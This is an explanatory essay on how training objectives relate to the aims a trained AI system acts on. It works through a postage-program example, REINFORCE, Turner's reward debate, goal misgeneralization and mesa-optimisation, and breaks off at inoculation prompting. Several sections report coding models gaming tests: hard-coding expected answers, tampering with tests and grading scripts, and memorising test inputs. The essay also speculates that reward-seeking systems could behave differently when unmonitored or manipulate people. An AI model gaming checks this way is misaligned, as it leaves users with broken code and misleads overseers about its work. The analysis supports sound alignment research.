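# What Fixes the Reasons a Trained System Acts On, as Distinct from Its Training Objective

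## Training objective, aim and reason

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training instead of writing it out line by line. They choose a number that measures performance, either a reward to be increased or a loss to be reduced, and the training process adjusts the system until that number improves. A system may have come to behave as it does because the number improved, and yet act for the sake of something else, or for nothing in particular. People often speak as if the system itself were pursuing the number, so that claim needs an argument. What a trained system acts for, and what settles this, are questions for both machine learning and the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something for a reason.

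Suppose developers have trained a coding system on a score from automatic tests, which are short pieces of code that run a program on a known case and compare the result with a stored answer. A shop asks the system to repair a program that calculates postage. Under the shop's written specification, parcels up to and including 2 kg cost £4 to send and heavier ones cost £7. The program charges £7 for a parcel of exactly 2 kg, so one of the shop's tests fails. The system changes a "less than" to a "less than or equal to", and all the tests then pass.

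At least four aims would explain the edit, and the edit alone doesn't show which one the system had. The system may have been trying to produce working code, meaning a program that charges what the specification says; to satisfy the user; to pass the tests, whatever they check; or to get a high score from the grader. The grader is the person, program or model that scores a system's outputs in training or testing.

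One aim can also serve another. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, in which a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which sends water to a house to poison the people inside, whose deaths are meant to bring down a regime. Each further "Why?" gives a wider description of the same arm movement. The coding case has the same layers, but "Why?" has more than one possible answer. The system changes the sign to make the test pass, and it may want the test to pass for the sake of the score, to please the shop, or for no further end. If it is aiming for working code, the passing test is evidence that the repair has succeeded and need not be a step towards anything.

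### What the objective is and what it changes

Coding systems of this kind run on language models, which are large neural networks that continue text. A network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These determine the policy, the learned rule that maps the system's inputs to its outputs. The policy is written π_θ(a | s), the probability that a system with parameters θ produces output a in situation s. In the postage case, s is the shop's request and any files the system has read so far, and a is the next piece of text it writes, which may be an edit or a command. Training is a very long series of small changes to θ, called parameter updates, and the training objective is the quantity that these updates raise or lower.

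Training usually begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and have it assign probabilities to each next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is about 1.39 when p is 0.25, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 1. The text supplies the correct token, and the model's guesses don't affect what text it sees next. By the end of pretraining, the model has learned a great deal about programs, and also about tests and graders, because people write about those too.

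Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model on its own actions. The model receives a task, reads files, edits them, runs commands and stops. A grader turns the result into a number, the reward, and updates then make the choices that preceded high reward more probable. Nobody supplies the right edit, so the model has to find it, and training cannot strengthen a course of action that never occurs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, argues that, as a result, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain exploits that would have earned reward, because they never tried them, and their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model. The reward usually goes only to the training program and is not among the model's inputs.

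Scores like the one in the postage example are used in real training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds such rewards. It takes a bug fix from a public code repository, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the broken code. A script then reports pass or fail, and that result is the reward. The team accepts the script only if it fails on the broken program and passes on the repaired one. Even so, some of the resulting tasks had instructions of only a few words, and some tests required the output to reproduce a typo in the original code. The training objective is therefore an imperfect measure of the intended task, which is what the developers want the system to do, because it can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones.

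### Three questions about one edit

Someone who asks why the system changed that line in the postage program may want to know why training produced a system that makes such edits, what moved the system to make this one, or what reasons there were in favor of it.

Philosophers commonly distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anyone, while a motivating reason is a consideration that does move someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce childhood obesity may count in favour of it and may also be what motivates her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her reason doesn't count in favour of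 the tax, though the tax may still be a good one.

The same entry distinguishes an agent's goals, such as becoming rich, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations in light of which someone acts. The distinction also applies to trained systems. A system's aim is what its behaviour is directed at, so that its choices change when the means to that aim change. A reason it acts on is a consideration that moves it to act by bearing on one of its aims. In the postage case, the consideration might be that the program charges £7 for a parcel of exactly 2 kg. This fact is equally relevant to writing working code, because the specification requires £4, and to passing the tests, because the stored answer is £4. So even a complete record of which facts the system responded to might not be enough to determine its aim.

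An explanation of an act can be true without giving the agent's reason. Othello mistakenly thinks Desdemona has been unfaithful and kills her for it. His reason is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. A training history explains an edit less directly than a belief does, by explaining why there is a policy that responds to failing tests in this way.

When a test is good, the answers to the three questions are so similar that they are easy to confuse. Suppose instead that someone at the shop has mistyped a stored answer, so that one test requires £4 for a parcel of 3 kg. The system adds a line: if the weight is exactly 3 kg, charge £4. The tests pass. Training may have produced a system that does this because edits that ended in a clean test report earned high reward, and updates made such edits more probable. What moved the system depends on its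 aim. If it aims to pass tests, it was moved by the fact that the stored answer is £4. If it aims to satisfy the user, it was perhaps moved by the fact that the shop asked for a clean report. Very little would justify the line, since the specification puts the price at £7, the shop will undercharge its customers, and there is good reason to tell the shop that the test is wrong.

Reward shapes a system during training, but developers commonly hold its parameters fixed after release, so nothing it then does for the shop earns a reward in the training sense. A released system could still aim at a grader's approval, but it might then resemble Othello, acting on the supposed fact that a grader will check its work when no grader exists. This difference between what trained a system and what it aims at is easy to miss in the textbook formalism of reinforcement learning. In slides for a talk, de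 Font Reaulx remarks that in a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent choosing actions for reward, the reward "teaches and is the target". The same symbol stands for both the signal that drives learning and what the ideal policy maximises, which leaves open whether a learned policy aims at the same thing.

The definition of an aim above is weak enough to apply to a program. It is close to the definition of a motivation in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, as a pattern in the system that favours actions it believes will lead to some outcome. That paper uses motivations only to predict outputs from inputs and makes no claim about the machinery inside, so even a tendency to close every open bracket counts as one. Many philosophers would require more before they spoke of acting for a reason. On one influential view, the agent must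 take the consideration to count in favour of the act, though critics reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without any such thought. The weak definition is enough to state the problem, but an aim that meets it may not be the system's own.

### Where the four aims part

When the tests are good, all four aims lead to the same repair. The differences show when a test is wrong or missing, or when the system has grounds to believe that nobody will run the tests. Suppose, for example, that the specification also requires a surcharge for island addresses and no test covers it.

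| Aim | Tests match the specification | A test contradicts it | No test covers the surcharge | System believes nobody will run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Repairs the comparison | Keeps £7 for 3 kg and lets the test fail | Adds the surcharge | Makes the same repair |
| Satisfied user | Repairs the comparison | Does what the shop would approve of, probably reporting the bad test | Adds it if the shop would miss it | Repairs what the shop will notice |
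| Passing tests | Repairs the comparison | Adds a special case for 3 kg | Has no reason to add it | Still makes the tests pass |
| High score from the grader | Repairs the comparison | Adds the special case, or alters the scoring script | Has no reason to add it | Has nothing to gain from the repair |

The table supposes a competent system with a single aim and correct beliefs about its situation. Real evidence is harder to read.

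*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3, so that a system could pass only by violating the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on a set of realistic repairs to large programs, but 2.9% of the time on a comparable set of short, self-contained problems. In a harder version of the short problems, where two tests contradicted each other, its pass rate was 92% under a loose instruction and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. A system that aimed only at passing tests would have ignored that instruction. But with similarly strict wording and the same kind of contradiction, GPT-5 still passed 54% of the time on the large programs, so an aim of doing what the user asks does not fit all of these results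 either.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of missing tests. Coding agents were given 30 programs to build, with visible tests for each feature on its own. A second, hidden set tested the features in combination, as the specification required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though the relation was loose. One agent's "compiler" was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of gaming. The table is surely gaming, but the gap in general is weaker evidence of it, because an agent that aims at working code but lacks the skill to make the parts fit together will also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is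 what one would expect if lack of skill were a good part of the explanation.

Cases in which nobody is checking separate the aim of winning the grader's approval from every other aim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe that a model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Without the grader, the first model, which they call a reward-seeker, loses what kept its behaviour in line with the developers' wishes.

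Counting bad behaviour does not show why a system behaved badly, because the usual counts are of acts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts tampering with the tests as reward hacking even in episodes where the model's answer was correct anyway. That suits a rule against touching the tests, but it leaves out the motive. Specification gaming, which is scoring well by a route the developers did not intend, is also defined by what happened, whatever the system was aiming at. The figures can be hard to explain with any simple account of motive. In an automated review of a Qwen model's attempts at its training tasks, *The Verification Horizon* reports tampering with the tests in 3.7% of attempts and interference with the evaluation scripts in 8.3%. Attempts with test tampering succeeded 47% of the time, against 60% overall. The model may have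 tampered mostly when it was already stuck, but in any case the presence of a trick does not show that the trick helped.

Motive still matters because it affects what a system will do in circumstances that training never contained. A follow-up to the behavioral selection essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, illustrates this with systems that cheat on tests. The cheating could come from a single aim of getting reward or from a patchwork of narrower tendencies that happened to suit the training tasks, and the two could look the same in training. A more capable system with the single aim would look for new ways to get reward as they arose, and these might include manipulating people. There is much less reason to expect cheating that comes from the narrower tendencies to extend that far.

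Finding out what moved the system to edit the postage program therefore requires answering three questions. The first is how a training objective changes a policy, and how much that leaves open about the policy's aims. The second is what would make an aim the system's own, and whether the training objective could be such an aim simply because of what the system is. The third is what evidence could distinguish one aim from another, whether from behaviour, from the reasons a system states or from measurements of its internal workings.

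## How a training objective changes a policy

Developers who train language models by reward commonly use refinements of REINFORCE, a family of rules for changing a network's parameters. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the rules and proves what they do on average. The simplest of them is:

Δθ = α · r · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

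Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a positive number that scales each step. The last term is the gradient of the log-probability of the action the system took. It has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which that log-probability changes as the parameter increases.

### One update

If the whole postage repair counts as a single action, one update goes like this:

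1. The policy takes in the situation s and assigns a probability to each possible output.
2. The system draws one output, a, at random in line with those probabilities. Suppose that it is the corrected comparison.
3. The grader runs the tests and returns a reward, say 1.
4. The training program computes the gradient for the output that the system drew, multiplies it by the reward and the learning rate, and adds the result to the parameters.

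The corrected comparison is now slightly more likely in that situation, and probably in similar ones. A reward of 0 would have left the parameters unchanged, and a negative reward would have made the edit less likely.

The reward is used only in step 4, where it scales the change to the parameters. The probabilities in step 1 depend only on s and θ, so deleting the reward after the update would not change the policy's outputs. Williams describes the reward as a signal sent to every unit in the network, but this signal arrives after the network has produced its output and affects only the weights (his word for the parameters).

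*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) compares training with reward to breeding dogs, instead of the more common comparison to giving a dog a biscuit. If you ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from those that do, kill the rest, and repeat, you eventually get a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever received a biscuit. The comparison is imperfect, since REINFORCE adjusts one network and does not choose among many, but it correctly treats reward as part of the process that changes the policy, rather than something the policy receives.

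The logarithm in the formula corrects for how often each action occurs. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a rare action produces a larger change when it occurs. An action with probability π therefore contributes π × r × (∇π / π), or r∇π, to the average update, and summed over all actions, these contributions give the gradient of expected reward. Williams proves that for networks in general, with a single learning rate, the average update is α times this gradient. REINFORCE therefore tends to raise expected reward, which is the training objective, but no step of the procedure calculates it. Williams notes that expected reward is a definite function of the weights but is "unknown to the learning system".

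Most real tasks take many actions. In Williams's version for longer episodes, the system receives a single reward at the end, and the training program adds up the gradients for all the actions and multiplies the sum by that reward. If the system opened an irrelevant file before it fixed the comparison, the update makes opening the file more probable too, so training takes many attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones. The trainer may also subtract a baseline from the reward, such as an average of recent rewards, in which case a reward of 1 changes nothing if the baseline is also 1.

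### A bandit with one parameter

A two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in reinforcement learning, is a slot machine with two arms. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0. The policy takes no input, has one parameter, θ, and pulls left with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, p is 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p after a left pull and −p after a right pull. Let the learning rate be 1.

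The system pulls left and receives a reward of 1. The parameter goes up by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the probability of left rises to about 0.62. After a second left pull, the parameter goes up by 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, to about 0.88, and the probability rises to about 0.71. A right pull gives a reward of 0, so the product is 0 and the policy does not change.

If training stops and the rewards are then swapped, so that only the right arm gives a reward, the policy still goes left about seven times in ten, and would do so even after a million pulls. Its expected reward per pull has dropped from 0.71 to 0.29, but neither figure appears in the policy as a reward, because the policy consists only of the number 0.88 and a formula that turns it into a probability.

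The means to reward moved from left to right, and the policy's choices stayed the same. If a system's choices must change when the means to its aim change, then this policy does not aim at reward. The example proves that training on reward can produce a policy that doesn't pursue reward. But this policy had no input that could have let it detect the swap, and a policy with richer inputs might be different.

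### Turner's argument and the replies

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner generalizes from this kind of mechanism. He argues that reward is not by definition what a trained policy pursues, and that a reward function is not a statement of the system's goals. A note he added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which train a policy without a separate model for predicting the consequences of its actions.

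Turner criticises textbooks for treating reward as both the signal that trains a policy and the goal the policy pursues. A standard introduction describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward signal, and Turner thinks many people take this to describe the trained policy's goal as well. He wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and says he once believed this himself.

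Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver reward. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been computing where the rubbish is and how to grip it, and the updates strengthen those computations. Suppose the robot later learns, correctly, that the button triggers the updates. Pressing the button itself would make it do so more often in future, and nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want that. The word "reward" suggests something any agent would want, so Turner proposes "cognition-updater" instead and asks why the robot would seize a button that delivers one.

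Turner argues that we can't in general infer that a policy wants reward from the fact that training selects for policies that get high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that optimise for it. He also doesn't think the convergence theorems of reinforcement learning support this inference. These theorems give conditions under which a learner is certain to end up with an optimal policy. In value iteration, for instance, the learner keeps a table of how much future reward each state leads to, and passes the values back from each state to the states before it, until a large reward far away affects what it does in its current state. Turner argues that a real system can't meet conditions of this sort, because one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

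The claim that reward functions don't encode goals is harder to assess. *Reward Functions*, a reference page on LessWrong, where Turner published, describes a reward function as encoding the goals and preferences people want a system to optimise for. Turner thinks this confuses reward with utility. A utility function represents how good outcomes are relative to one another. In the REINFORCE formula, reward scales a change in the parameters, and trainers choose it for that effect. For example, they may reward intermediate steps that have no value in themselves because this speeds up learning.

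Williams's theorem partly supports Turner's opponents. If the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, then the reward function ranks policies, and training tends to move the policy up that ranking. A developer can reasonably use the reward function to specify, imperfectly, which policies she prefers. But the theorem gives no reason to attribute the ranking to the policy itself. The bandit policy ranks higher after two rewarded pulls than it did at the start, but it never has access to the ranking.

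Some of the dispute is about words. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper that distinguished a training process's objective from that of the system it produces, made this point in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that one can call the reward function an objective and still hold that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations that already exist in the network. This seems right, and the name does no harm unless people draw conclusions from it, which Turner complains they do. In a retrospective on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes a talk in which he says Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, made this mistake. A reader suggested that Bengio may have meant only that training searches for policies with high reward. Turner replied that Bengio had been speaking of what trained policies do outside the situations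 they were trained on.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a more substantial objection. He agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will come to favour choosing actions for their expected reward. Lukas Finnveden added that a system can often gain from doing this, because where people supply the reward, it can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highly. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answered that a system might never try the actions that reveal the difference between the two policies, and that other pressures in training could outweigh a small advantage in reward.

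Christiano may be right about what training tends to produce, but his objection does not refute the conceptual claim that a trained policy need not pursue reward. His argument depends on the system's abilities and the details of the reward, which would be irrelevant if trained policies pursued reward by definition.

By December 2025, language models were gaming their tests often enough for people to ask whether Turner had been wrong. On 19 December, Turner (2025) replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that a model which hard-codes the expected answers to tests is gaming the specification, and that this doesn't show that the model is pursuing the reward signal itself. He stands by both conceptual claims and still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that puts reward first, though he now thinks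 such a system is more likely than he did in 2022.

He did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, so a system could come to pursue reward as its main aim only if it thought about reward early in reinforcement learning. He assumed that a system would know nothing about reward at that stage, much as people come to care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model learns about reward in pretraining. It may begin by reasoning that a certain edit will score well, and if it does, the update can strengthen that reasoning along with the edit.

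This makes reward-seeking more plausible in language models than Turner's original essay allowed (he said there that he had not analysed the pretrained case). But reward-seeking still doesn't follow from the definition. On the revised account, a model would come to seek reward the same way the robot comes to seek rubbish, through updates that strengthened what it was already computing.

### Systems that represent reward when they act

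Turner's 2023 note sets aside systems that plan. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. When a direct optimiser acts, it evaluates specific courses of action against a reward or loss function and picks the best. An amortised optimiser applies a learned mapping from situations to solutions, as the bandit policy does on a very small scale. Only the direct optimiser has to represent reward when it chooses.

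AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combines the two. Its networks suggest promising moves from experience, and a search then estimates how likely possible continuations are to end in a win and favours the moves with the best estimates. AlphaGo was rewarded during training for winning, and it also chooses moves partly by estimating its chances of winning.

A simpler case is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model, a separate network that estimates how good an answer is, selects the one with the highest score. The combined system represents reward when it acts, but the language model alone may not. So whether "the system" represents reward may depend on which components count as part of it.

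Even a planner has only a model of reward, which can differ from whatever delivered the reward in training. A planner for the bandit would have a record that left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. If someone told it about the swap, it could correct the record and switch to right before any pull there had been rewarded. If nobody told it and it had no way to learn, it would keep pulling left to get a reward that was no longer there.

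The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further and argues that Turner's conclusion fails even for the methods to which he limited it. Suppose we train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on the same bandit. We give it the rewards from its past pulls as input and occasionally swap the arms during training, but the update rule is still REINFORCE. If we then freeze the parameters and swap the arms again, the network pulls the wrong arm a few times, receives no reward, and switches to the other arm. A training method with no model of its environment has produced a policy that in effect has one and uses it to get reward.

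Gwern concludes that the nature of a training algorithm doesn't determine what the resulting system pursues. The reverse also holds. The recurrent network could be replaced with a rule that stays with the last arm while the rewards continue and otherwise switches, which would do nearly as well with a tiny fraction of the computation.

This is a good objection to the claim that REINFORCE can't produce a policy that pursues reward. The recurrent network's choices change when the means to reward change, so by that test it aims at reward, at least within the bandit. But the example depends on using the reward both to weight the updates and as an input to the network during training. After the freeze, it is only an input. If someone rigged that input to show rewards for the left arm while the right arm was producing them, the network would go left. It pursues what the input shows because the trainer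 supplied that input and kept swapping the arms. This is consistent with Turner's conceptual claims. The crude switching rule also passes the test, which is a reason for some caution, since few people would say that the rule has goals in any rich sense.

Other systems keep learning while in use. If the one-parameter policy kept updating after the swap, a rewarded right pull would lower the probability of left from 0.71 to about 0.54, and a second would lower it to about 0.41. The policy and update rule together adjust to the reward, although the policy itself still doesn't represent it. The adjustment can be slow, because a policy that goes left 99% of the time takes 100 pulls, on average, to try the right arm, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Released language models mostly don't learn this way, but one commenter on Turner's restatement expects that the first systems with human-level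 abilities will still receive a reward signal in use.

A capable system that kept learning might also foresee its own updates. If Turner's robot cares about clearing up rubbish, it would then have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would gradually make the robot care about the button instead. Jacob Cannell, a critic of the essay, objected that a system able to predict the updates could equally well predict the reward and pursue it. It could, but its existing aims would determine whether it did. A system can reason about reward as something to avoid, so finding reward represented inside a system would not be enough to show that the system pursues it.

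### Next-token prediction

Pretraining changes a policy in nearly the same way. In slides for a course at the University of Toronto, Grosse and Ba, in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*, compare the two kinds of update for a network that sorts images into digits. Under REINFORCE the network guesses a digit, and the update raises the probability of that guess if it was right. In ordinary supervised training the update raises the probability of the right digit, whatever the network would have guessed. For text, the supervised update is:

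Δθ = α · ∇_θ log π_θ(correct token | text so far)

This is the REINFORCE formula with the correct token in place of the action and the reward fixed at 1.

Prediction loss and reward can even change a policy in the same way. Suppose the one-parameter policy is trained to predict a text in which every word is "left", and it starts by giving "left" a probability of 0.5. Training on two words raises the probability to 0.62 and then to 0.71, through exactly the same changes as the two rewarded pulls. The loss on each further "left" is about 0.35. If training stops and the text switches to "right", the loss on each word jumps to about 1.22, but the model still gives "left" a probability of 0.71. Like the reward, the loss determined how the parameter changed, but the model does not use it to make predictions. Turner says in his essay that a similar lesson applies to loss signals. When a released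 language model writes a reply to the shop, there is ordinarily no loss to compute, because no stored text supplies the correct next token.

A large language model is closer to the recurrent network than to this toy. It has the preceding text as input, so a long run of "right" would shift its predictions without any change to its parameters. That shift does not by itself show that the model aims at low loss. In pretraining the text is fixed, so a model can lower the loss only by giving better probabilities. A system that aimed at low loss would also use other means when it had them. In a conversation, where its own words become part of the text, it might steer towards repetition, which is easy to predict. Pretraining gives the model no chance to steer the text, so no update directly favours doing so. A network could still have come to generalise in that way, but the fact that training lowered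 its loss is no evidence that it did.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text written by people who had aims. Given a bug report, a pretrained model may write a working repair because repairs often follow bug reports in the code it learned from. The repair may read like the work of a programmer who cares what the shop charges for a 2 kg parcel. The training loss helps explain why the model writes such repairs, but this explanation holds equally well whether the model cares about the parcel, the loss, or nothing.

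## Why the same training can produce different aims

Reward depends only on what a system does, whatever its aim. A system that aims to write working code and one that aims to pass tests make the same repair to the postage program, so the grader gives both the same reward. If every training case were like this, the reward would not explain why training had produced one of these systems rather than the other.

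### The underdetermination argument

Two policies, A and B, can give every output the same probability on every input seen in training. Because a grader scores outputs, A and B would then have the same expected reward on all of these inputs, and in pretraining they would have the same loss. The training objective therefore doesn't distinguish A from B, even if they have different aims and would act differently on an input that training never contained. If training produces A rather than B, something other than the objective must explain why.

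In REINFORCE, influences other than the reward can affect an update, because the update multiplies the reward by the gradient of log π. Two networks with identical outputs receive identical rewards, but their gradients can differ because the gradient depends on how the parameters produce the output. The result of training can therefore depend on what the network already represents, which parameter changes raise the reward fastest, the order of the examples, and the text that surrounds them. Researchers call a learner's tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit its data equally well its inductive bias.

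Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem for induction in general. Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People expect an emerald first examined after that date to be green rather than blue, but the emeralds already examined do not by themselves justify this expectation.

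The argument assumes that the two aims lead to the same output on every training input, which is a demanding condition. If even a few training tasks contain a wrong test, a system that aims to pass tests will receive more reward than one that aims to write working code. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. When training updates cover that text, two systems that reason differently have different outputs even if they submit the same program.

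The conclusion is also limited to the objective. Someone who knew the starting network, the data and the order of the updates might still be able to predict which aim would result. The conclusion does not show that the trained system has either aim, since a table of memorised responses could match both on the training inputs.

### Many rewards for one policy

A related result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to find a reward function that an agent's behaviour maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 and noted that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

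Potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a year earlier, gives less trivial examples. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total for every path from a given starting state changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

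Suppose the postage program can be in three states: broken, repaired and submitted. The original reward is 1 for submitting a repaired program and 0 for everything else. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be 5 for "repaired" and 0 for the other two states.

| Move | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Broken to repaired | 0 | 5 |
| Repaired to submitted | 1 | −4 |
| Broken to submitted | 0 | 0 |
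| Repaired back to broken | 0 | −5 |

Under either reward, repairing the program and then submitting it earns a total of 1, and submitting it broken earns 0. The system can't gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the program, because each break subtracts the 5 that the next repair adds. An optimal policy for one reward is optimal for the other, so observing the policy could never show which reward the system was maximising, even though the shaped reward alone might suggest that it enjoyed repairing programs and disliked handing them in.

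Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem gets worse if the agent may make mistakes. They treat a policy as the result of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into choices. A planner that maximises a reward R and a planner that minimises −R choose the same actions in every situation. So does a planner that ignores the reward and just produces the same policy. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore fits all of these combinations. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the strange combinations are about as simple as the sensible one.

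Some of this ambiguity may be only verbal. If a system's aim is whatever its choices consistently promote as the available means change, then a system that skilfully minimises −R has the same aim as one that maximises R. But whether a behaviour reflects an aim or a mistake affects what we should expect the system to do. A system that adds a special case for a 3 kg parcel may be aiming to pass tests, or it may be aiming for working code and have misread the specification. If it became more skilled, it would drop the special case only if it had been aiming for working code.

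### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of the underdetermination argument in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and everything else gave 0. A program generated a wide variety of levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore have made the same moves in training as one trying to go right.

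The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot. It still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to use them for something other than the reward.

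The agent's score in the test levels can hide this. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that doesn't care about coins will sometimes run into one, so the trained agent's score need not reflect even a weak interest in them. The paper suggests that the difference between the two scores may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

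Instead of aiming to get the coin, the agent might have been aiming to go right or to reach the end wall, which was also always next to the coin. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

Training also produced a second learned component, the critic, which helps train the policy by estimating how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So a single training run, with one reward function and one set of levels, produced a policy that went right and a critic that gave high values to being at the wall, and neither tracked the coin.

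Small changes to the training levels changed what the agent learned. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced how often the agent missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a training level, the agent went on to collect coins anywhere. The reward function stayed the same, but in some training levels an agent could now go right and miss the coin, so the reward could favour collecting the coin over going right.

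The agent does not always learn the better aim as soon as the reward favours it. In a maze game from the same set of experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they moved the cheese around within a region near the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the learning method.

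The coin and the wall are a different case from the shaped reward above. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from work on inverse reinforcement learning between rewards that are interchangeable because one is a transformation of the other, and rewards that merely agree in the situations observed so far. The same behaviour is best under R and R′ in every situation, so it makes little practical difference which of them we attribute to a system. Rewards for coins and for moving right agreed only because of where the coins were, and they diverged in a new level.

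### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

Discussions of such cases often use terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2019). The base objective is the training objective, the criterion by which training selects a policy. The trained network may itself be an optimiser, searching among possible plans for those that do best by some criterion represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise, and an observer might reconstruct it by inverse reinforcement learning.

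For the coin agent, the base objective is the reward for coins and the behavioural objective is going right. The agent may have no mesa-objective, because a network could move right past obstacles without comparing plans, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An aim in the weak sense is closer to a behavioural objective than to a mesa-objective, because it requires only that a system's choices change when the means of achieving the aim change.

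Langosco and colleagues suggest a test for whether to attribute a behavioural objective to a system. They compare how probable the system's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be under a fixed rule that isn't optimised for anything. In a small grid maze, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing some reward. For a policy that got lost when its starting point moved, the probability was about 0.07. But the comparison needs prior probabilities for the candidate rewards, and if two rewards fit the path equally well, the choice between them depends on those priors. The observer then needs the same kind of extra assumption that inductive bias supplies for the learner.

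### The same answers under different prompts

With language models, researchers can keep the training answers fixed and change only the text around them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of short maths questions with answers in capitalised Spanish. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too.

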